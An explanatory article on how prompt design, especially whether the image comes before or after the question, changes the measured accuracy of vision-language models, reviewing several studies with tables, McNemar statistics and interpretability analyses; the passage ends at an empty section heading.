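# How prompt design distorts evaluations of vision-language models: image position, extra tokens, requested length and refusals

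## How a vision-language model reads a prompt and how its answer is scored

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about what a picture shows. Researchers mostly measure them by visual question answering: they collect images and questions to which they already have the answers, put each question to the model, and count how many it gets right. The count depends on the model. It also depends on the prompt format, which is everything in the prompt except its content: the order of image and text, the labels on the answer options, the wording of the instruction, and the tokens that software adds around all of this. (A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or a piece of one.)

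### The parts of a prompt

Suppose an evaluator has a photograph of a living room, with a cat asleep near a television showing football, and wants to test whether a model can tell what the cat is doing. The evaluator writes one short question and attaches the photograph, but the model receives a much longer input, which the table below shows in full. The photograph, question, system message and answer instruction come from *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of five open models by Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues. The template tokens follow *Qwen2-VL* (2024), the report on an earlier generation of Alibaba's Qwen models. The two answer options are invented for this example.

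| Part, in order | What stands there | What an evaluator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Template tokens | A marker that opens a message, and the role name "system" | Nothing, short of bypassing the template |
| System message | "A chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant," then a sentence about helpful, detailed and polite answers | Reword or drop it |
| Template tokens | A marker that closes the system message, another that opens the next message, and the role name "user" | Nothing, short of bypassing the template |
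| Image | A start-of-image marker, hundreds or thousands of image tokens, an end-of-image marker | Move it behind the text, repeat it, change its resolution |
| Question | "What is the cat doing?" | Move or repeat it |
| Options | "A. Sleeping" and "B. Eating", each on its own line | Reorder or relabel them, change the punctuation, drop them |
| Answer instruction | "Answer with only the option letter (A or B)." | Reword it, ask for a longer answer, drop it |
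| Template tokens | A marker that closes the user's message, and one that opens the model's | Nothing, short of bypassing the template |
| Answer prefix | Empty here | Add words such as "The answer is:" |

The answer options alone can be formatted in many ways, and there is no standard. *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) names three parts of the format: the option ID is the letter or number, the option delimiter is the mark that sets it off (the dot in "A."), and the option separator is whatever stands between one option and the next. The A-OKVQA test set uses lowercase letters in double brackets and a line break after each option, while MMBench, another multiple-choice set, uses uppercase letters, dots and semicolons. Instructions also vary between papers that use the same questions. For the MMStar test set, *Loop to Look Better*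 (2026) uses an instruction to select the correct answer from the options above, while *BOS Summary* (2026) uses one to give the word "Answer" and the final answer between pairs of asterisks.

Evaluators supply a list of messages, each with a role and with contents marked as image or text. A chat template, a small program that comes with the model, turns the list into a single string, adding the template tokens. Developers train each checkpoint (each released version of a model's weights) on a specific format, according to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* page. Qwen models mark the roles with special tokens, while LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use as a baseline, uses the plain words USER and ASSISTANT. Some chat models have no system role, according to Hugging Face's *Multimodal templates*.

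A template can also change the order the evaluator chose. The Llama Vision template, printed in full in Hugging Face's *Multimodal Chat Templates for Vision and Audio LLMs*, keeps the contents in the order the evaluator listed them. But *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Gan, Song and colleagues, 2026) observes that templates for LLaVA-style models put the image tokens before the text. If an evaluator tries to compare image-first and question-first prompts using a template that always puts images first, both prompts will reach the model in image-first order.

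Evaluation software can add more text to the prompt. In the open-source program lm-evaluation-harness, an evaluator can set a system instruction and a prefix that follows the marker for the model's turn. The documentation page *chat templates* gives "The answer is: " as an example of such a prefix.

### From pixels to an answer

The image passes through a vision encoder, a projector and a decoder, which is the language model. The encoder, which *Counting Circuits* (2026) calls a "visual tokenizer", cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. LLaVA-1.5, for example, divides a 336×336-pixel image into 14×14-pixel patches, so it produces 576 vectors (24 rows of 24). The projector, a small network, then maps these vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The mapped vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model's context "like the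 embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says of Qwen2.5-VL.

The number of image tokens depends on the model and the image's resolution. Qwen2-VL cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches, merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, and adds start and end markers, for a total of 66 tokens. Qwen3-VL merges patches in the same way. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave it blank square images with sides of 256, 512 and 1,536 pixels, which produced 64, 256 and 2,304 tokens. In the prompts of Abhinandan and colleagues, the average image took up 2,305 tokens on Qwen3-VL, or 97% of the prompt, while the system message and question together took up about 65.

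The decoder is the language model proper. From the whole sequence it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (under greedy decoding, the most probable), appends it, and repeats. If z stands for the prompt and y for the answer, the probability of the answer is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | z) = p(y₁ | z) × p(y₂ | y₁, z) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, z) × …

When the instruction asks for a single letter, the score depends on the model's prediction at one token position, so anything in the prompt format that affects that prediction also affects the score.

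This design has lasted through several generations of models. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the newer Qwen3.5 as inserting visual tokens into the text stream in the same way, although most of its layers use a form of attention that needs less compute. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL also sends features from three levels of the encoder directly into the decoder's first three layers. These features go into the positions that the image already occupies, so the sequence's length and order don't change.

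### The causal mask

Inside the decoder, the sequence passes through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. In each layer, attention lets the vector at one position (its hidden state) take in information from the vectors at other positions. A causal mask limits the token at position i to information from positions 1 to i. The software applies the mask by setting the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, so that softmax, the function that converts scores into weights, gives those positions a weight of zero. Because every layer has the same restriction, a later token cannot influence an earlier one, even indirectly.

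In a question about a picture, only text placed before the image can affect the image tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues checked this with the living-room photograph. They asked Qwen3-VL two questions about it, one about the sport on television and one about the cat, and compared the hidden states of the image tokens across the two. With the image first, the states matched exactly (a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer). With the question first, the similarity fell with depth, to 0.825 at the last layer. One photograph is weak evidence for the 0.825 figure, but the exact match holds for any image because it follows from the mask.

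The system message normally precedes the image, so it affects the image tokens. On NaturalBench images, the same group measured a mean similarity of 0.91 between image tokens produced after a system message and those produced from the image alone.

The mask also applies within an image. In Qwen3-VL's decoder, an earlier patch cannot use information from a later one, although the encoder, which works in both directions, has already let them exchange information. Google's Gemma 3, by contrast, lifts the decoder's mask within each image, so all the patches in an image can use information from each other, but not from text that comes after the image.

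### Two ways to read an answer

An evaluator can let the model write an answer and then parse the text, or can compare the probabilities of the option letters without generating any text. The two methods can give different results on the same prompt. Suppose that at the first answer position of the cat question, the decoder gives the word "The" a probability of 0.6, the letter B 0.2 and the letter A 0.1. If the model generates text, it writes "The cat is sleeping." A parser that accepts only the bare letter marks this wrong, while one that also accepts the text of an option marks it right. Comparing the letter probabilities selects B, which is the wrong option.

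Parsers vary widely in strictness. Rosenthal and colleagues accept only an exact match, so they mark "A." wrong when the label is "A". Abhinandan and colleagues let the model write up to 16 tokens and take the first "Yes", "No" or option letter. Strict matching tests instruction following as well as vision, which can distort comparisons between models. *VHELM* (2024), a Stanford-led evaluation of 22 VLMs, scored its multiple-choice questions by exact match and found open-weight models well behind closed ones. It suggested that a likely reason was the open-weight models' failure to follow even simple instructions.

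Comparing letters avoids that problem, but it always returns one of the options. It therefore can't register a muddled response or a refusal, which is a separate outcome. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the method is common for text-only models and rare for VLMs, and they advise against relying on it alone. Generated text is closer to what a user would see.

### Test sets and metrics

Five test sets appear repeatedly in research on prompt format. The sizes below come from Abhinandan and colleagues for the first three and from Rosenthal and colleagues for A-OKVQA.

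| Test set | What it asks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | Whether a named object is in the image, yes or no; a test for hallucination, meaning statements about things that are not there | 9,000 questions |
| NaturalBench | Two questions about each of two images, built so that a model cannot do well by ignoring the picture | 1,900 groups of four |
| Winoground | Which of two captions fits which of two images, where the captions use the same words in a different order | 400 groups |
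| MMStar | Multiple-choice questions on general visual understanding, with the options inside the question text | Not given |
| A-OKVQA | Four-option questions that call for knowledge from outside the image | 1,145 questions |

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Group accuracy is stricter because a group counts only if the model gets every question in it right. Guessing yes or no at random yields 50% accuracy but only about 6% (1 in 16) group accuracy on groups of four. LLaVA-1.5 said "Yes" to everything under one of the prompt orders that Abhinandan and colleagues tried, which gave it 50% accuracy on POPE and zero group accuracy on NaturalBench. The two measures also differ widely for models that work better. With the image first, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 79.2% of the individual NaturalBench questions correctly but only 35.1% of the groups. If its four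 answers in each group were independent, it would have got about 39% of the groups right, so its errors are spread over more groups than chance would produce.

Coverage is the share of responses that contain a valid answer in the requested form. Under exact matching, accuracy cannot exceed coverage. If a model has 60% accuracy, 80% of its valid answers are correct when coverage is 75%, but only 60% are correct when coverage is full.

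The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes when only the prompt format changes. It reveals changes that accuracy hides, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B 100 requests as plain text, and then again with a long stretch of irrelevant filler. The model refused 54 requests each time, but 16 of the 100 outcomes changed, 8 in each direction. The group warns that the models it tested are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, so some of those flips may be noise. A flip rate therefore needs a baseline from running the identical prompt twice.

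### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

When an evaluator tries two prompt formats, the same questions go through both, and the comparison should use that. Items with the same outcome under both prompts say nothing about which is better. The exact McNemar test sets them aside and looks only at the items that changed. If the format made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With n changes, of which k went in the rarer direction, the two-sided p-value is

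p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ,

with a ceiling of 1, where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n.

Zhang and colleagues compared text requests with the longest filler to the same requests with a blank image of almost the same token count. With the image, refusals rose from 54 to 86 out of 100. The outcome changed for 34 requests, 33 towards refusal and 1 away from it. The sum in the brackets is therefore 1 + 34 = 35, and p = 2 × 35 / 2³⁴, about 4 in a billion. For the case described above, with 8 flips in each direction, the same formula gives p = 1.

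Pairing helps most when the effect is small. If accuracy on 100 questions rises from 50% to 56% because six answers change from wrong to right and none change back, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 2/2⁶, or about 0.03. Someone who treated the two runs as separate samples of 100 would get a p-value of about 0.4 and conclude that there was no effect.

The test assumes that the items are independent. The four questions in a NaturalBench group share images and wording, so Abhinandan and colleagues apply the test to whole groups. A small p-value shows that a difference is consistent, but not that it is large. On POPE's 9,000 questions, a gap of two percentage points can give a p-value below 0.0001, so evaluations should report the size of the gap and its confidence interval alongside the p-value.

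### Ability and displayed performance

Suppose the model answers B, that the cat is eating, when the cat is actually sleeping. This shows how the model responds to this prompt, but not what it can do, since another order or instruction might produce the right answer. It also doesn't show what information the model holds, because the hidden states may encode that the cat is sleeping even if no prompt gets the model to say so.

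Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. To find out what information a model holds, researchers look inside it with tools such as the logit lens, which passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's output layer and reads off the nearest words. When Abhinandan and colleagues applied it to the living-room photograph, patches on the cat produced "asleep" and "striped", and patches on the television crowd produced "soccer" and "stadium". This is decent evidence that the model holds that information. However, the method is approximate, as they acknowledge, and a readable patch does not guarantee that the decoder can use its content when it answers.

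To measure what a model can do, evaluators need its score under a good prompt, and finding one means trying several. In the same study, moving the question alone raised group accuracy by up to 17.5 points. But the best score from many prompts is partly luck, so evaluators should choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure the final score on another.

A published benchmark score normally records a model's behaviour under one prompt format. A high score is stronger evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. If a model gets most NaturalBench groups right under some prompt, it can do the task, because guessing would not produce that result. A model that gets few groups right may be unable to see the difference between the images, or the prompt may have put the question in the wrong place.

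## How much accuracy depends on where the image sits

LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything when the question came before the image. When Abhinandan and colleagues put the image first without changing the wording, its accuracy on POPE rose from 50.0% to 87.1%. An evaluator who tried only the question-first prompt would have concluded that the model could not tell whether an object was in a picture.

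### Image-first against question-first

Most models lose less than that. The table shows the results for all five models in the study, each given the same content in both orders. Gains are in percentage points, and a positive number means the image-first prompt did better. POPE is scored by single question, and NaturalBench and Winoground are scored by whole group.

| Model | NaturalBench, question first | NaturalBench, image first | Gain on NaturalBench | Gain on POPE | Gain on Winoground |
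|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% | 8.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% | 17.5 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% | 7.9 | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 22.6% | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Gemma is the exception, as its three differences are all compatible with chance. The other models' twelve differences all have p-values below 0.0001. But Winoground has only 400 groups, and Gemma's 95% confidence interval there runs from −5.2 to +4.3 points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

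The gaps look larger in group accuracy than in accuracy on single questions. On single NaturalBench questions, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 75.3% to 79.2%, a gain of 3.9 points, compared with 8.1 in group accuracy. The effect also appears when models answer in their own words. On 2,000 open-ended validation questions from VQAv2, another question-answering set, the same model scored 81.1% with the question first and 83.4% with the image first. The gap also depends on image resolution. On 916 large NaturalBench images, it grew from about 5 points at 64 image tokens to 8 points at 324, then levelled off. Shrinking images to save computing time may therefore also reduce the order effect.

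Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found wider gaps, from 6.1 to 26.1 points, on MMStar, RealWorldQA (questions about real-world scenes) and AI2D (questions about diagrams). Their question-first prompt also put the answer options before the image. Each cell below gives image-first accuracy, then question-first accuracy.

| Model | MMStar | RealWorldQA | AI2D |
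|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 61.6% / 35.5% | 61.8% / 38.2% | 83.6% / 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% / 45.3% | 67.8% / 60.0% | 84.5% / 69.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% / 44.9% | 71.6% / 65.5% | 88.0% / 78.5% |

They also ran Qwen2.5-VL without any picture, and it scored 26.6% on MMStar and 59.3% on AI2D. Compared with those scores, adding the picture raises accuracy on MMStar by 35.5 points when it comes before the question but only 18.7 when it comes after. On AI2D, the gains are 25.2 points and 10.0 points. With the question first, the model therefore loses about half of the picture's benefit on MMStar and about 60% on AI2D.

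These figures are similar across laboratories, even with different evaluation methods. Gan and colleagues evaluated the answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated, whereas Gupta and Gandelsman compared the scores the same model gave to the candidate answers. The gaps were 16.7 and 16.8 points on MMStar, 7.3 and 7.8 on RealWorldQA, and 17.6 and 15.2 on AI2D, respectively.

Gan and colleagues also recorded a much larger drop for an older model, Idefics2. When the image came last, its accuracy fell from 75.1% to 29.5% on MMBench and from 30.2% to 17.3% on MMStar. A model that failed to use the image and guessed among four options should score about 25%, so some of the loss on MMStar probably comes from answers that the scoring software could not read.

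### Four positions for the image

Moving an image from the front of a prompt to the back takes it past the instruction, the question and the options all at once. In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) separated these steps by testing seven open models with the image in four positions. The study used 300 questions from each of six test sets, including A-OKVQA, EuroSAT (satellite photographs) and Pets (pet breeds). Zhang compared the probabilities of the option letters, so the results did not depend on parsing the models' answers.

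| Position of the image | Decisions changed | Mean accuracy, all seven models | Four Qwen models | Three other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 70.8% | 74.5% | 65.8% |
| Between instruction and question | 4.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% | 65.7% |
| Between question and options | 18.5% | 67.4% | 73.4% | 59.4% |
| Last | 41.0% | 52.2% | 64.8% | 35.3% |

A short instruction before the image barely lowers accuracy. Abhinandan and colleagues found much the same for the system message. On Qwen3-VL-8B, putting it before the image instead of after raised group accuracy by about one point on NaturalBench and by 3.8 points on Winoground.

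Accuracy falls by 3.4 points on average when the question comes before the image but the options still follow it. It falls another 15.2 points when the options and the closing request to answer with a letter also come before the image. This may partly explain why Gupta and Gandelsman, who moved the options along with the question, measured larger gaps for Qwen3-VL-8B than Abhinandan and colleagues did with yes-or-no questions. The test sets also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

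The averages combine very different results. Putting the image last lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 37.6 points for Idefics3. On Pets, which has 26 options, the accuracy of the three non-Qwen models fell from 57.4% to 4.3%, about what guessing would give.

Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. Qwen3-VL-8B got 83.3% of the Pets questions right whether the image came first or last, yet 19.7% of its answers differed between the two orders. Zhang's method involves no random sampling, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain these differences.

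With 300 questions, even the direction of a small effect is unreliable. The smallest Qwen model appeared to gain 4.0 points on EuroSAT when the image came last, but the gain disappeared on the full set of 2,700 questions (53.1% against 52.9%). On the three test sets that Zhang ran in full, the average loss was larger than in the samples, with accuracy falling from 69.3% to 45.0%.

### What the controls rule out

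Most of the accuracy lost by moving the image from first to last remains when the model doesn't have to compare options in a list. Zhang tested this on A-OKVQA and EuroSAT by showing the models one option at a time, asking a yes-or-no question about each, and taking the option with the highest odds of "yes", so that the order of the options could have no effect. Moving the image from first to last still lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 52.4%, compared with a fall from 66.5% to 49.8% when the options were listed as usual. Particular letters don't explain the effect of position either. When Zhang reassigned the letters while keeping the options in order, the share of decisions that changed with the image's position was 41.2%, compared with 41.0% before.

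As another control, Zhang replaced each picture with a uniform grey field of the same size, to test whether position has an effect regardless of what the picture contains. On A-OKVQA, moving the grey field changed between 19% and 62% of decisions, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 72% for real pictures. Oddly, when the image came last, Idefics3 answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the grey field but only 22.7% with the real photograph.

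The grey-image results on EuroSAT carry very little information. All decisions changed for two models and none changed for the other two. EuroSAT has the same ten options for every item, so once every picture is the same grey square, the 300 prompts are in effect one prompt repeated 300 times, and the flip rate can only be 0% or 100%. Each model's flip rate therefore amounts to a single observation, which is weak evidence for Zhang's conclusion that some models need real image content for the position effect on EuroSAT and others don't.

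Distance is harder to separate from position. Zhang counted the tokens between the end of the image and the model's answer. On A-OKVQA there were 45 to 51 with the image first, 31 to 33 with it between the question and the options, and 4 to 6 with it last. Accuracy was lowest when the image was nearest to the answer, but moving the image later always shortens the distance, so the sweep can't show whether distance or order is responsible. In the summary, Zhang mentions pairs of prompts with equal distances in which 14% to 72% of decisions still changed. But elsewhere Zhang states that the study did not vary distance independently, and the paper gives no breakdown for the pairs, so the question should count as open.

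### A dip in the middle or a steady decline

In both Zhang's results and those of Gan and colleagues, accuracy is generally higher with the image at the front of the prompt than at the back, but the results differ for the positions in between. In Zhang's four-position averages, accuracy holds steady at first and then declines towards the back. Gan and colleagues describe a U-shaped curve, in which accuracy is high when the image is first, collapses when it is in the middle, and partly recovers when it is last.

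Gan and colleagues had four models generate answers with the image inserted at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of the way through the text tokens in steps of 10%. Only their plots provide evidence of a U shape, with accuracy dipping when the image is near the middle. Their table for images placed halfway doesn't support the dip, because all 14 of its baseline accuracies match those in the table for images placed last to the second decimal. Two different positions are unlikely to produce 14 exact matches, so a copying error seems likely.

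Gan and colleagues parsed the answer from generated text, while Zhang compared the probabilities of the answer letters. Zhang's four image positions are all boundaries between parts of the prompt, but a position used by Gan and colleagues, such as 30% of the way through the text, can fall in the middle of a sentence or an answer option.

A second sweep in Zhang's appendix helps to decide between these explanations. It inserts the image after 25%, 50% and 75% of the text tokens and still reads letter probabilities. For the four Qwen models, mean accuracy rose from 62.6% at the three-quarter point to 64.8% with the image last, a partial recovery after a dip, as in the U-shaped curves. For the three other models, it fell from 40.6% to 35.3%. Accuracy was lower at the three-quarter point than at the end in 18 of the 42 combinations of model and test set.

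A dip can also appear with letter probabilities, so the readout alone can't explain the disagreement. The choice of positions is a better explanation, at least for Qwen models, because accuracy falls when the image interrupts a piece of text. In the clearest case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 35.3% on EuroSAT with the image first, 30.0% with it last, and 14.3% with it at the three-quarter point, which is probably inside the list of ten options. Few evaluators would put an image there on purpose, so the steady decline is the better guide to ordinary prompts. The U shape shows the risk of using software that inserts images at arbitrary points.

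### Commercial models and developers' advice

The models discussed so far are all open, but *Image First or Text First?* (Wardle and Sušnjak, 2025) tested three commercial ones: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku (labelled Claude 3 in some places and Claude 3.5 in others). It used 795 American school exam questions from M3Exam, some with several images, and 2,318 single-image questions from M3COTS, which require several steps of reasoning. The study compared prompts that put images before, after or within the text. Every prompt ended with a request to think step by step, so the models wrote out some reasoning before they answered.

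Overall accuracy differed little between image-first and text-first prompts. Wardle and Sušnjak report M3COTS accuracy separately for different kinds of question. Pooled across those kinds, accuracy with the image first was about 4 points higher for Gemini, about 2 points higher for GPT-4o and about the same for Claude. On M3Exam, the gap was under one point for all three models. They found no statistically significant difference between the two orders over M3COTS as a whole.

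Some question types showed large gaps, in both directions. On questions about recognising molecules, where the options in the text refer to other options inside the picture, GPT-4o got 32% right with the text first and 67% with the image first. On calculations of wages per head, it got 73% right with the text first and 58% with the image first. But this sample has only about 25 questions for each of M3COTS's 92 question types. With so many small groups, a few large gaps will appear by chance, so these need further testing before they are treated as findings.

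One of their controls suggests that part of the effect doesn't depend on images. They took 363 algebra questions with formulas in the picture, typed the formulas out, and tested the same orders in plain text. GPT-4o scored 35% when the question came first and 64% when the formulas came first. The gap was smaller with the pictures, where it scored 45% and 55%.

Developers mostly recommend putting the image first. Wardle and Sušnjak report that Google and Anthropic both recommend it, and that OpenAI's community pages describe it as often helpful. Abhinandan and colleagues found the same advice, without an explanation, on most of the model cards they consulted (developers' documentation for released models). The measurements support the advice for most open models, but the order made no measurable difference for Gemma 3, whose card also recommends image-first prompts. The evidence is weak for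 the three commercial models, although their overall image-first scores were either higher than their text-first scores or within a fraction of a point of them.

These commercial models date from 2024, and none of the studies described here tested newer ones, so the evidence does not cover the current flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The open models tested include Qwen3-VL, but only in versions of up to 8 billion parameters. The largest tested model whose size is public is Gemma-3-27B.

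Larger models can also be sensitive to image position. In Zhang's sweep, the loss from placing the image last shrank from 13.3 points for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to 10.3 for the 4-billion version and 3.5 for the 8-billion one. But Gupta and Gandelsman measured a gap of 19.0 points on MMStar for the same 8-billion model. In tests by Gan and colleagues, the MMStar gap was slightly wider for the 7-billion version of Qwen2.5-VL than for the 3-billion one.

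### Several images or examples

When a prompt contains several images, their order can also affect accuracy. Tan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Order Matters*, gave models a caption and four images to choose from, and moved the correct image through the four option slots. Across 5,000 such questions, the open model IDEFICS-v2 did best when the correct image was first or last. In a related task, where each option was an image with its own caption, Qwen-VL-Chat never chose the correct pair when that pair was in either middle slot.

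Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that models give extra weight to the beginning and end of the input. A simpler possibility is that the models are biased toward answering "A" or "D". The experiment can't separate these explanations because each image position always has the same letter.

Order also matters for worked examples, which evaluators sometimes include to show a model what kind of answer they want. Tan and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four captioned faces on several versions of the OpenFlamingo model. Orders that worked well for one version often did not work well for another, and the rank correlation between two of the versions was −0.09, which is practically zero. An evaluator who finds a good order for one model therefore can't assume it will work well on another. All of these models are at least two years old, and the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones.

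Whether the text comes before or after the images may matter less when there are many images. On MuirBench, a test of reasoning over several images, Gan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored almost the same with the images first (45.4%) as with them last (45.2%), and that the 3-billion-parameter version did better with the images last.

### Questions drawn inside the picture

An evaluator can also avoid choosing an order by drawing the question into the image. In *Cure or Poison?*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) added a white strip below each picture, printed the question on it in black letters, and dropped the separate text question. They used 1,000 POPE questions about objects that were in the picture and absent objects that would be plausible there.

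When the question was printed on a strip added to the image instead of being given as text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 80.2% to 84.3%, but LLaVA-1.5 fell from 84.0% to 55.0% and InstructBLIP, another older open model, fell from 74.4% to 54.0%. Both older models answered "Yes" 99% of the time, much as LLaVA-1.5 does when the question precedes the image. A blank strip of the same size changed accuracy by less than one point in all three models, so the printed words caused the changes. They lowered accuracy even when the models also received the question as ordinary text, with LLaVA-1.5 scoring 64.0%.

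The gain for Qwen is less certain than the losses. It shrank from 4.1 points to 1.9 when Qwen also received a text prompt to answer the question in the image, which LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP had needed because they otherwise tended to describe the picture. Wang and colleagues also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which adds noise, and 1.9 points is only 19 questions. Some of the gain may come from a stronger tendency to answer "Yes". Qwen had answered "Yes" on 32% of questions when about half called for it, and drawing the question into the image raised that share to 38%. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the model recognized objects better, and cite examples in which it correctly located small or half-hidden ones. Its captions give this some support, since the share that mentioned an absent object fell from 32.3% to 24.7% when the request for a description was inside the image.

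## Why a question placed before the image is poorly used, and what repairs it

Most VLMs answer less accurately when the question comes before the image, which Abhinandan and colleagues call the question-first paradox. The result is surprising because image tokens can take in information from a question only if it comes before them, so one would expect an early question to help a model as it helps a person who then knows what to look for. In their account, an early question does change how the model represents the image, but the model then makes little use of the question when it picks an answer. Their evidence that the representation changes is stronger than their evidence that the question is underused.

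### How an early question changes the image tokens

One NaturalBench question is whether an adult is chasing a child. With the image first, the logit lens decoded some image patches as words such as "boy" and "running". With the question first, it decoded the same patches as "ahead" and "chase", which are closer to the question's wording. Qwen3-VL-8B nevertheless answered correctly only with the image first.

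To measure the change, the group compared each patch's hidden state at layer 18 with its state when the model received the image alone. With the question first, the average cosine similarity was 0.86, compared with 0.91 with only the system message. In the most affected patches, it fell to 0.62.

It is less clear that the change points the model to the right part of the picture. In the living-room photograph, a question about the cat and one about the television changed the image tokens in almost the same way. Only about 5% of the change depended on the question, and even that part was spread across the whole picture. The logit lens probabilities for cat and sport words in the image tokens also varied with the question, but not in a consistent direction. This is one photograph, so it shows only that a question can change the image tokens a lot without targeting the relevant part of the picture.

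Attention maps offer some evidence that placing the question between two copies of an image helps direct attention to the relevant region. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same image twice, with the question either between the copies or at the end. When the question was about the colour of a football player's bib, placing it between the copies shifted the second copy's attention from the ball and the kicker to that player. The paper shows similar shifts for two diagrams, but three examples cannot establish how often this happens.

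### What the answer draws on

A model computes the first token of its answer from the hidden state at the last position in the prompt. Abhinandan and colleagues studied that position on 150 yes-or-no questions that Qwen3-VL-8B got right with the image first and wrong with the question first. They measured how much of the position's attention went to the question and how much to the image, and used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct answer at each layer.

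| Measure at the answer position | Question first | Image first |
|---|---|---|
| Peak attention to the question | 0.068 | 0.148 |
| Peak attention to the image | 0.237 | 0.094 |
| Final probability of the correct answer | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Early commitment to a wrong answer | 41% of cases | 2% of cases |

The group concludes that the model makes little use of a distant question and settles early on an answer based on the image. But part of the contrast between the two orders comes from how the group chose the 150 questions. Every question-first answer in the sample is wrong and every image-first answer is right, so the final probabilities had to differ. Runs that end in a wrong answer are also more likely to show early commitment to one, whatever the cause. The group describes these figures as illustrations of the mechanism, not as estimates of its average size.

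They therefore used attention knockout on 250 other yes-or-no questions, chosen without regard to how the model had answered. This method stops the answer position from taking information directly from a chosen stretch of the prompt by setting its attention scores for that stretch to minus infinity in all 36 layers. The rest of the model works as before. As a control, they blocked attention to a random stretch of text of the same size. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

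| Links cut | Question first | Image first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Answer to image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Answer to random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Only the two large drops are distinguishable from zero. Cutting the links to the question hurts only image-first prompts, while cutting the links to the image hurts only question-first prompts. This double dissociation is good evidence that the order changes the route information takes to the answer.

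The experiment doesn't show that the change of route lowers accuracy. Before the intervention, the model got 57.6% of these questions right with the question first and 58.8% with the image first, a difference of three questions. Both scores are far below the model's overall accuracy on single NaturalBench questions, so this sample may not be typical.

The dissociation could also arise because the answer position draws on whichever part of the prompt came last, since that part already combines information from the image and the question. The knockout removes only direct links, and the group stresses that the question's content can still reach the answer through tokens in between. In a question-first prompt, those tokens include the image tokens, which have already taken in information from the question, just as the question tokens take in information from the image in an image-first prompt.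 If so, an answer that depends on the image tokens doesn't necessarily ignore the question.

A result from another model is also a reason not to assume that question-first answers are generally based on the image. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Words or Vision* that putting the text first made Phi3.5 follow the text over the image more often. Their text included information that could compete with the image, not just a question about it, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

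### Where the two orders diverge inside the model

Gupta and Gandelsman used activation patching to look for the layer at which question-first processing goes wrong. They ran the model with the question first and with the image first. At one layer of the question-first run, they replaced the last token's hidden state with the corresponding state from the image-first run, then ran the remaining layers. If the answer became correct, the replacement state contained information that the question-first run lacked.

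They tried this on InternVL2-8B with questions that the model answered correctly only when the image came first: 487 from MMStar, 250 from RealWorldQA and 700 from AI2D. Transplants before layer 17 repaired few answers. The repair rate rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and then levelled off. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar pattern on MMStar. They conclude that the failure is concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers.

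Their own training experiments don't support a location that narrow. Their repair briefly trains the model on each test question to bring its question-first answer closer to its image-first answer, and they varied which layers the training could change. On MMStar, InternVL2-8B scored 35.5% with the question first. Training layers 5–9 raised this to 60.7%, and training layers 16–20, the best choice, raised it to 61.7%. All six layer ranges they tried recovered more than 25 points, and the best and worst differed by about 15 questions out of 1,500. On AI2D, the score rose from 64.5% to 82.0% when they trained layers 0–4, 83.0% with layers 18–22 and 80.1% with layers 25–31.

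The repair works at almost any layer, though slightly better in the middle ones. The ablation therefore can't confirm the patching result, but it doesn't refute it either, because training one layer can make up for a fault in another. Patching the last token also can't pinpoint the fault. It shows that by about layer 20 of an image-first run, this token holds the information needed for the answer, but the fault that prevents this in a question-first run could lie earlier, in the hidden states of the question or the image.

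### Distance, training order or the mask

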